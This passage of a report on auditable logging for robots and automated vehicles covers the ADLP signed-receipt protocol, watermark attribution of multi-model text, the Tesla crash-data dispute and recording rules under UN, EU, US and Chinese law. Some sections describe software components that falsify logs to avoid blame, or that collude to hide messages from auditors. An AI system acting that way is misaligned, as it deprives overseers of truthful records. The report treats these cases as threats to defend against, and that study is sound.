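Six minutes is far too much for ordinary clock drift over one day. If the battery controller shows that the robot had power from 8:00 and the first heartbeat came at 8:06, the recorder probably starts too slowly in the morning, and the hospital should keep the robot still until the recorder is ready. If the six minutes are missing from the middle of the afternoon, the auditor should find out who had access to the robot. As with coverage, the hospital needs a separate ledger for each kind of data.

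A ledger can balance even when the log is poor. The hospital could have balanced the original ledger by honestly declaring one gap of 5 hours and 57 minutes, but coverage would still have been 40.5%. The timing of gaps matters too. If declared gaps make up 2% of the day and 3 out of 10 known collisions fall within them, the chance of this being a coincidence is less than 1 in 1,000. The cause may be innocent, such as a cable that comes loose on impact, but the recorder is still failing during the events that the hospital most needs it to record.

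Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose a similar measure for software agents. Their "gap burden" is the total duration, or number of steps, of the phases of a job missing from the record. They also measure coverage, the share of phases recorded, and note that a system with 90% coverage could be missing one step or a thousand. They acknowledge that coverage alone can't distinguish a phase that didn't happen from one that nobody recorded. Robots have an advantage here, because the battery controller provides the total time that the log should account for.

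Heartbeats don't show that a sensor works properly, either. A frozen camera could send the same image every second, with a new number each time, and the ledger would still balance. The software can check for identical images, which are suspicious because random noise normally makes each one slightly different. This check wouldn't detect a lens covered in dust.

### Recording a message at both ends

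The programs inside a robot can also check each other. Yoon and Shao's *ADLP* (2019) presents an accountable data logging protocol for robots whose programs come from different suppliers. These programs communicate by publishing and subscribing. For example, one publishes camera images, and any program that needs them subscribes.

Yoon and Shao assume that any of the programs may keep false records to avoid blame. In their example, one program sends a camera image of a stop sign to a second program, which should recognise the sign but misses it. The second program then logs that it received a different image, or logs nothing. With ordinary logging, an auditor can't tell whether the first program's record is true. A program may also invent a message, write a record in another program's name, or enter a false time.

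The protocol relies on digital signatures. Each program has a private key that it uses to sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed. A message then goes through these steps:

1. The sender calculates a hash of the message and its sequence number, and signs the hash.
2. It sends the message together with the signature.
3. The receiver calculates its own hash, signs it and returns it as a receipt.
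4. The receiver logs the hash and both signatures.
5. The sender logs the message, the receiver's hash and both signatures.
6. An auditor later compares the two entries.

Each program therefore holds the other's signature. Suppose the hospital robot's obstacle detector warns the driving program that a person is 20 centimetres ahead, and the robot keeps going. If the driving program leaves the warning out of its log, the detector's log still contains a receipt signed by the driving program. The sequence number prevents the detector from reusing an old receipt as proof of a warning it never sent. A signed receipt could also have settled Cruise's dispute with California's DMV over which video the company had shown.

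Yoon and Shao tested the protocol on a one-tenth-scale self-driving car that used a camera and a laser scanner to follow an indoor track. They measured the following costs:

| Measure | Ordinary logging | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Average processor use | 83.2% | 88.7% |
| Sender's log entry for a steering message | 69 bytes | 359 bytes |
| Sender's log entry for a camera image | 921,687 bytes | 921,977 bytes |
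| Total volume of log data | 100% | 101.1% |

The car used 77.2% of its processor without any logging, so the signatures added about as much processor load as ordinary logging did. Hashing and signing took about 3 milliseconds for a steering message and 3.5 for an image. This delayed each message by roughly twice that time, because both programs have to sign. The car could still send 60 images a second, more than the 20 it needed.

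*Towards Explainability Robotics Performance Analysis* interprets these results as a loss of performance. That is fair, but the loss seems acceptable for a small car with few sensors. A humanoid that signed its joint data 100 times a second would be a harder case, because the extra 290 bytes in each of the sender's entries would add about 1 gigabyte a day to the 1.7 gigabytes of data. Signing one batch per second would reduce this to about 10 megabytes, although a power failure could then leave up to a second of data unsigned. Yoon and Shao say the protocol still needs testing on full-sized systems.

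Two of their design choices matter for safety. First, the sender waits for a receipt for each message before sending the next. The receiver must therefore return receipts to keep getting messages, but a driving program that failed to return one would also stop getting obstacle warnings. A robot maker might prefer to keep sending the warnings and log the missing receipt. Second, the car keeps running if the log server fails. This avoids a sudden loss of control, but the car can then drive without a record, so it also needs a heartbeat.

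### When both ends leave something out

If the sender and the receiver agree to log nothing, the protocol can't reveal that a message existed. Yoon and Shao prove that a program can't hide its exchanges with an honest partner, but two dishonest programs can hide what passes between them. They give the example of programs from the same supplier. When one company writes all the software in a robot, it controls both ends of every internal message.

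The method is therefore more useful between systems that belong to different organisations. When the hospital robot calls a lift, the lift's controller can also log the request, and the hospital controls that log. If the lift's log shows that it carried the robot at 2:15 p.m. and the robot's log has no entry for the journey, one of the logs is wrong or incomplete. Door controllers, charging stations and the wireless network can provide similar records at little extra cost, though none of them would show how the robot behaved on the ward.

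A message can also be false even when its two entries match, so the protocol wouldn't have caught the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin. Yoon and Shao show that the logs can establish the order of two messages unless all the programs involved collude, but not the exact time of each.

The protocol also does not help if no sensor detects an event. If the robot brushes past a patient too lightly for its contact sensors to register, no program sends a message about the touch, so there is no receipt and no missing number. The chain is intact, the heartbeats continue and the ledger balances. Only an outside camera, a witness or a different kind of sensor could reveal the touch. The hospital can estimate how often the sensors miss events by staging some, as described for the recorder.

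### Recovering information from a missing log

*Auditable Agents* also reports an attempt to recover information when a group of language models has written a text together and the logs are missing. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe the method in detail in *When Only the Final Text Survives*. Each model has a secret key that slightly changes how likely it is to choose each word. Readers don't notice, but the choices form a pattern over a longer passage. An auditor who has all the keys moves a window along the finished text, calculates how well its words fit each key, and marks a boundary where a different model's key starts to fit best.

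In tests with four to six models, the method assigned about 82 to 87% of the text to the right model. It also got the order in which the models took over from each other largely right, with a similarity to the true order of 0.91 to 0.95 out of 1. In a harder test, the researchers used transcripts of failed tasks and removed all the models' names. The method identified the model responsible for the failure in only 21.5 to 24.5% of cases. The other methods did so in at most 4.2%, but an investigator who relied on this one would still blame the wrong model about three times out of four.

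The method is unlikely to help much with physical robots. It relies on text that survives and contains a pattern the models added as they wrote. A robot's movements and their physical effects carry no such pattern. If a language model inside the robot wrote its plans, the method might show which model wrote "enter the lift", but not whether the robot entered it or whom it touched on the way. Nian, Yuan and colleagues tested only software agents, and say that robots may need requirements that their framework lacks. Their evidence also comes from tools they developed themselves.

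They state two limits that apply to any kind of log. First, if nobody recorded a piece of information and it left no trace elsewhere, no later analysis can recover it. A log without the robot's position, for example, can't show whether the robot blocked a fire door, however carefully the hospital protected the log. Second, signing an old log today can't show whether anyone changed it earlier, so a hospital that starts protecting its logs only after an accident will have trouble convincing anyone that the earlier entries are genuine.

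### Benavides v. Tesla

Even a complete log is no use to someone who can't get it. This is one of the issues surrounding *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida.

On 25 April 2019, a man was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

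The dispute over the data is less well documented than the verdict. Electrek's *Tesla is under NHTSA probe for not properly reporting crashes involving Autopilot* accuses Tesla of misleading the police and the plaintiffs to hide crash data. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, and the jury's decision on who was to blame for the crash doesn't settle whether the accusation is true.

According to the same article, such a dispute can arise because a Tesla automatically sends the company a "collision snapshot" after a crash. Tesla therefore usually knows about the crash within minutes and holds evidence that others may need. The police and the injured people may not know what the company received.

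Outsiders can struggle to tell a technical fault from concealment. After the trial, NHTSA opened an inquiry because Tesla had reported many crashes months late, although the rules then mostly required a report within one or five days of the company learning of the crash. Tesla said that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem. This explanation may well be true, but NHTSA still decided to check whether any reports were missing and whether the ones it had were complete.

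Such disputes would be easier to resolve if, when a car uploaded its snapshot, it also sent the file's hash, the time and the car's identity to an independent body. The hash wouldn't reveal anything about the driver or the crash, but the body could later use it to confirm that the file had existed and that the one produced in court was the same. This wouldn't work if the crash destroyed the connection before the car could send anything, and it wouldn't force anyone to hand over the file.

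Tesla is appealing the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs argue that the jury had enough evidence that Tesla misled the driver about the safety of Autopilot and that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla in a brief that asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

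### Who should hold the records

Cryptographic protection of a log depends on how independent the holder of the anchors is. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about CloudTrail, Amazon's service for keeping protected logs of activity in its cloud. Customers can check these logs for changes, but they have to trust Amazon, which is a problem if their dispute is with Amazon. A hospital has the same problem if it relies on the robot's maker for both the log and the proof that the log is genuine.

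| Holder | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Understands the data and can search the whole fleet for the same fault | May be liable for the accident, and can delay or limit access |
| Operator, such as the hospital | Can secure the data immediately and compare them with its own cameras and staff reports | May also be liable, may be unable to read the maker's format, and can lose a local copy |
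| Independent body | Has less reason to alter or withhold the data | Costs money, creates another place from which video can leak, and may depend on the maker for funding or expertise |

Records held by the robot's maker are the weakest evidence in a dispute with the maker, although they are convenient for finding faults and a small hospital may have nobody who could analyse the data itself. Having the operator hold the records only partly solves this problem, because a hospital might want to hide that its staff ignored a warning. And if only Boston Dynamics can read a Spot robot's service logs, a customer that keeps its own copy still depends on the company to interpret it.

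Having an independent body store everything would be expensive and bad for privacy, so for the hospital robot it probably makes more sense to divide the storage. The hospital keeps the encrypted video and the motion record, with a second copy in another building in case of fire. The maker gets the motion data and the clips it needs to fix faults. The independent body receives only the hashes, the gap entries and the daily totals from the ledger, which together take up less than a megabyte a day.

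This arrangement would let an auditor detect a change or deletion by either the hospital or the maker, as long as the record had been anchored beforehand. It wouldn't restore a deleted video, so the second copy is still needed. The hospital should also insist that the maker document the data format, and the contract should state who may see the records and how quickly. Without such a contract, a patient or an outside auditor would have to rely on whatever access the law provides.

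## What laws and standards require robots to record

Some laws require a machine to keep data, while others only require a company to report accidents it hears about. Self-driving road vehicles are subject to both kinds. Most other robots are subject to few recording requirements, and the documents that deal with robot logging most directly are voluntary standards.

### The UN rules for automated vehicles

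On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes common vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for self-driving vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, each vehicle must carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Manufacturers must also monitor how their vehicles perform on the road and report the results.

The rules come in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve types of vehicle before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN vehicle documents. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is similar but serves as a model for national rules. NHTSA explained in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*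 (2026) that each signatory should start its own process for adopting all or part of it. The June vote therefore did not oblige American manufacturers to fit a DSSAD.

In its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will enter into force around the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

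The recorder keeps two kinds of data, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. It makes a time-stamped entry when somebody switches the automated system on or off, when the vehicle leaves the conditions the system was designed for, and when the system falls back on an emergency response. It also stores continuous data on the vehicle's motion and what its sensors detected around a triggering event such as a collision.

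Early drafts left open whether this series had to include images. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the experts working on the recorder agreed to make images mandatory, from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the responsible working party accepted the change in May and that the final text includes the working party's amendments.

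If the first contact had been the only trigger in the Cruise accident, seven seconds of images would have shown most of the dragging but ended 1.8 seconds before the car's final stop.

The time-stamped entries would also show when a driver switched the system off, which could help settle disputes like the one over Tesla's five-second rule. But Regulation 185 covers automated driving, so it doesn't apply to the supervised version of Full Self-Driving, which that dispute is about.

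The DSSAD would have recorded very little about Waymo's cars passing school buses. It would have saved no images without a collision, and it would have made no time-stamped entry if the driving system stayed on, within its intended conditions and without an emergency response. A car could pass a bus illegally and have no DSSAD entries between leaving the depot and returning to it.

### Access, retention and monitoring

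Investigators should not need the manufacturer's own software to read a DSSAD. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let them retrieve the data through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are in the vehicle or elsewhere. In a vehicle that a person can also drive, the display would show when the system was switched on or off, but access to the exact times would be limited to protect personal data. Investigators would have better access than they do to Spot's service logs, which only Boston Dynamics can read. National law will largely decide who has the right to use the interface.

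An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, treats 2,500 time-stamped entries as equivalent to about six months of use, or roughly 14 a day. A recorder of this kind eventually overwrites its oldest entries, and these figures suggest how long they might last. Images take up far more space, so they may not last as long.

The monitoring duty is more likely to reveal unflagged behaviour than the recorder is. Waymo found its first school bus event through field monitoring, and a manufacturer that must monitor its fleet could search for similar cases. The duty is important because the regulations rely more on safety management and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, as the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them told the forum in March.

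But the public may never see what the manufacturers find. In *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) complains that reports on driver-assistance systems, including reports of near-collisions, go to national approval authorities and remain closed to researchers. If the authorities treat reports on automated vehicles the same way, outside auditors will still depend on bus cameras and witnesses.

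### The dispute over near misses

A recorder triggered only by collisions misses every event in which a vehicle nearly hits someone. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, describes the challenge as finding a set of data that explains near misses and emergency manoeuvres as well as collisions. The British government submitted a paper on near misses to the UN's recorder group in January 2025, and the European Commission later proposed a trigger based on time to collision (TTC).

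TTC is the time until two road users would collide if they carried on as they were:

TTC = distance / closing speed

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) towards a pedestrian standing 14 metres ahead. The time to collision (TTC) is about one second. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a figure invented for this example, the recorder would save the images even if the car stopped just in time.

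The distance and closing speed used for time to collision (TTC) are difficult to calculate when road users are not heading straight for each other. Two cars approaching each other on a country road, each travelling at 80 kilometres per hour, have a closing speed of 44.4 metres per second. When they are 50 metres apart, the straight-line TTC is 1.1 seconds, although each stays in its own lane and they pass safely. A trigger based on straight-line TTC would fire for almost every oncoming car.

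Predicting each vehicle's path avoids these false alarms, because the two cars' paths never meet. But the prediction may come from the same software that drives the car. If that software hasn't detected a pedestrian, it can't calculate how soon the car will hit them, so the trigger fails in a case that auditors most need recorded. A slow car can also behave badly without a short TTC. If a car passes a school bus at 8 kilometres per hour with a child 5 metres ahead, the TTC is more than two seconds, so the threshold in the example would not trigger a recording.

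The Commission evidently considered both methods. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the Commission's September 2025 analysis of "Euclidean" TTC, presumably the straight-line version, and a December proposal for a "Euclidean and predicted" trigger. In between, OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers, and CLEPA, which represents European suppliers, submitted their own position on the idea.

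In May 2026, OICA and CLEPA argued that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for heavy-vehicle recorders if they have to store the data for several months. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), which summarises their paper, they also think two other triggers, the vehicle's last stop and the activation of its safety systems, are unreliable signs of a crash. They would accept a trigger for a detected collision, combined with either an optional airbag trigger or a new independent one.

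Limited storage makes it harder to record hard braking as well as crashes. If a lorry's recorder has room for five recordings and hard braking triggers two a day, each will last only two or three days before a new one replaces it. A crash recording could be lost before an investigator asks for it. Locking crash recordings or storing them separately would prevent this, but the recorder would still need more space to keep months of hard braking.

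An airbag trigger can miss a lorry hitting a pedestrian. A 20-tonne lorry travelling at 50 kilometres per hour would slow by only about 0.2 kilometres per hour on hitting a 75-kilogram person, so the airbag would probably not inflate. A good recorder would therefore need a collision trigger that uses cameras or contact sensors. An auditor interested in near misses would also want records of the hard braking that OICA and CLEPA want to leave out. One compromise would be to log the time and force of each hard stop, which takes only a few bytes, and save images for a random sample of the stops.

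The UN group has not settled the question of recording near misses. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the group's March 2026 notes, near misses belong to the second phase of the work, and the group still needs clearer concepts and a clearer idea of how recording them would improve safety. The Commission submitted a proposal for that phase in February, and the group scheduled a discussion of the phase for 6 to 8 October in Berlin.

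Any change is years away. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group responsible for the driving rules has asked for a mandate to prepare at least two rounds of amendments. It expects intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029. The request doesn't mention near-miss triggers, so the amended rules may not include one.

### The EU's AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

The UN rules don't apply to a delivery robot inside a hospital. In the European Union, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation are the two main laws that could require it to keep records.

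Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help its provider and user monitor how it works. For most systems, the article doesn't list particular events or set a sampling rate. However, systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, must log at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who checked the result.

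Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both articles cover only logs the organisation controls, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Authorities can ask the provider for the logs, but the three articles give a patient no right to see them.

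If the articles applied to the hospital robot, its maker might decide to log only faults, emergency stops and alerts, which would leave out the half minute when the robot blocked the fire door. An authority could object that the log should help identify risks like this, but it would first have to learn about the blocked door from another source.

These duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as biometric identification and recruitment. For AI in products that other laws regulate, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

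Under the original AI Act, a robot that used machine learning for a safety function would often have had to comply with both that Act and the Machinery Regulation. Under the Omnibus compromise that the European Parliament and the Council reached in May 2026, the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission can add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation.

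The logging articles will therefore affect most working robots only if the Commission adopts similar rules for machinery, or if their use is on the AI Act's own list. That list might cover a hospital robot that scans faces in the corridors to find a missing patient. Self-driving cars were already outside the three articles, because the EU regulates their safety through vehicle approval.

### The Machinery Regulation

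The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers most robots sold for factories, warehouses and hospitals. Its Annex III, which is unrelated to the AI Act's annex of the same number, sets out the safety requirements. Three of them concern records:

- A machine must collect evidence of any intervention in software or hardware that matters for its safety, whether legitimate or not.
- Its control system must keep a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software for five years after each upload.
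- If the machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, it must record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep them for one year.

The log of software versions would help an auditor check whether a robot's behaviour changed after an update. But the regulation requires this log only for safety software, so an update to the program that plans the robot's route might not appear in it.

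The requirement to record safety decisions is the closest EU law comes to requiring a recorder for ordinary robots. Suppose the hospital robot uses a neural network to detect people and slow down near them. If it brushed past a patient, the recorded data might show that the network hadn't detected anyone. An auditor who knew the time of the incident could find the failure even though no alarm had sounded.

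Many robots may fall outside this requirement. A robot that stops when a conventional laser scanner measures an obstacle closer than a fixed distance has no self-evolving safety system. It is also debatable whether a neural network is self-evolving if its training ended before the robot left the factory. Choosing where to wait for a hospital bed is usually not a safety function, so the data would probably not explain why the robot stopped in the fire door.

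The software log and the recorded safety decisions serve only to show an authority, on reasoned request, that the machine complies with the regulation. The regulation doesn't entitle the hospital, a patient or a researcher to read them.

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products a right to data that the product generates and the holder can readily obtain. A European hospital with a Spot robot could try to use this right to get readable data about a fall, although the manufacturer may be able to withhold some of the data as trade secrets. The law covers only data that exist, so it doesn't help with hours that the robot never recorded.

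The new Product Liability Directive has a similar limit. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it has. If the company refuses, the court can presume the product was defective. This makes it riskier to withhold a log, but a company that kept no log has nothing to disclose, so the directive could give companies a reason to record less unless they have a duty to record.

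### Crash reports in the United States

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles and of cars with driver-assistance systems that control both steering and speed, such as Tesla's. A crash counts if the automated-driving or driver-assistance system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies generally have five days to report a serious crash, such as one in which someone died, someone went to hospital or a pedestrian was hit. They report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly.

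NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require vehicles to record anything. A company has to report a crash only after learning of it, so a company whose cars send less data may have fewer crashes to report. NHTSA publishes many of the details it receives, but companies can ask it to redact parts they consider confidential, as Tesla has done with its crash descriptions.

The order also leaves out misconduct that doesn't lead to a crash, such as the illegal passes of school buses by Waymo's cars.

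In 2026, NHTSA asked the White House budget office to reinstate its approval to collect these reports for another three years. The agency wants to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. That could make the reports easier to use, but it makes the order less likely to expand to cover near misses.

California's vehicle code requires self-driving cars to have a separate mechanism that stores sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. Thirty seconds of data is more useful than the UN's seven for finding out what led to a crash. But the code sets no minimum recording time after the collision, which is when the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian.

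### China's recorder and identity codes

China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a data recorder in cars, buses and lorries with automated driving systems. Like the UN's DSSAD, the recorder logs events such as switching the system on or off and stores more detailed data around a collision. It helps investigators reconstruct an accident, but an auditor could not use it to review an ordinary day of driving.

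A newer standard, GB 44721:2026, sets requirements for the driving systems themselves. China published it on 30 July 2026, and according to GlobalAutoRegs it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative at the UN said in January 2026 that the national rules would build on the draft UN text and add more detailed provisions. The Chinese rules could therefore become stricter than the UN rules before the second phase.

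China has introduced a platform that assigns each humanoid robot an identity code. If a robot knocked somebody over in a shopping centre and walked off, the code could help investigators identify the robot and its maker. It would also help them match a witness's video with the right robot's log. But the code can't show what the robot did unless the robot also kept its own data.

### Voluntary standards

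IEEE 7001, a 2022 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency for several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For investigators, the higher levels call for a recorder much like the ethical black box. The standard is voluntary, but a hospital buying a robot could use the purchase contract to require the maker to meet one of these levels.

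ISO/IEC 24970 deals specifically with logging by AI systems and became a draft international standard in 2025. It could help companies comply with Article 12 of the AI Act, which leaves most of the details open. Even once the standard is final, companies will be free to comply in other ways. Robot makers have less reason to adopt it since the Omnibus, because the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery.

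Neither standard requires a robot to record its whole operating day. A buyer who wants that has to write it into the contract, along with the coverage required for each kind of data and a rule for declaring gaps.

### Robots that no recorder duty reaches

Robot vacuums are probably the largest group of robots exempt from the Machinery Regulation, which excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment. A home humanoid such as NEO might also qualify, although the drafters did not have such machines in mind.

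The Machinery Regulation applies only to products placed on the market from January 2027, so a hospital could use an older robot for another ten years without any of the new logs. The regulation also exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

Small delivery robots that drive on pavements are generally not motor vehicles in the UN's categories, so they need no DSSAD. In Europe the Machinery Regulation may cover them, but in the United States the rules vary by state and mostly deal with matters such as speed and weight.

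No general rule requires robots in American workplaces to carry a recorder either. An employer must tell the federal workplace-safety agency within eight hours if a worker dies, and within 24 hours if one is admitted to hospital, has an amputation or loses an eye. If a warehouse robot bruises a worker's leg, the employer doesn't have to make such a report, and the robot doesn't have to keep any data about it.

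### The rules compared

| Rule | Machines | What starts it | What is kept, and for how long | Who may read it | Would unflagged behaviour appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (law, expected from early 2027) | Automated road vehicles | Listed events; collisions and similar triggers | Time-stamped entries; motion and sensor data, with images for 7 seconds either side; probably months | Depends on national law | Rarely in the recorder; possibly through the manufacturer's monitoring |
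| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) (law, from December 2027 or August 2028) | High-risk AI systems, but not machinery directly | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Automatic logs for at least 6 months | Provider, deployer and authorities | Only if the provider chose to log it |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III (law, from January 2027) | Most new industrial and service robots in the EU | Interventions, software uploads and, for some robots, safety decisions | Software log for 5 years; safety decisions for 1 year | Authorities, on reasoned request | Some missed detections, but little else |
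| Standing General Order (US law) | Automated vehicles and cars with advanced driver assistance | The company learns of a crash | Crash reports; no duty to record | NHTSA; the public, with redactions | No |
| California vehicle code (state law) | Self-driving cars | Collision | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before; 3 years | Mainly authorities and investigators | No |
| GB 44497-2024 (Chinese law) | Automated cars, buses and lorries | Listed events and collisions | Time-stamped entries and detailed data; limited storage | Mainly investigators | Only around a listed event |
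| China's humanoid platform | Humanoid robots | Registration | An identity code, not a log of behaviour | Depends on the platform | No |
| IEEE 7001 (voluntary) | Any autonomous system | Depends on the chosen level | Depends on the chosen level | Depends on the group and level | Possibly, at higher levels |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (voluntary) | AI systems | Events the company chooses to log | Depends on the company and the law | Depends on the company and the law | Only if the company chose to log it |
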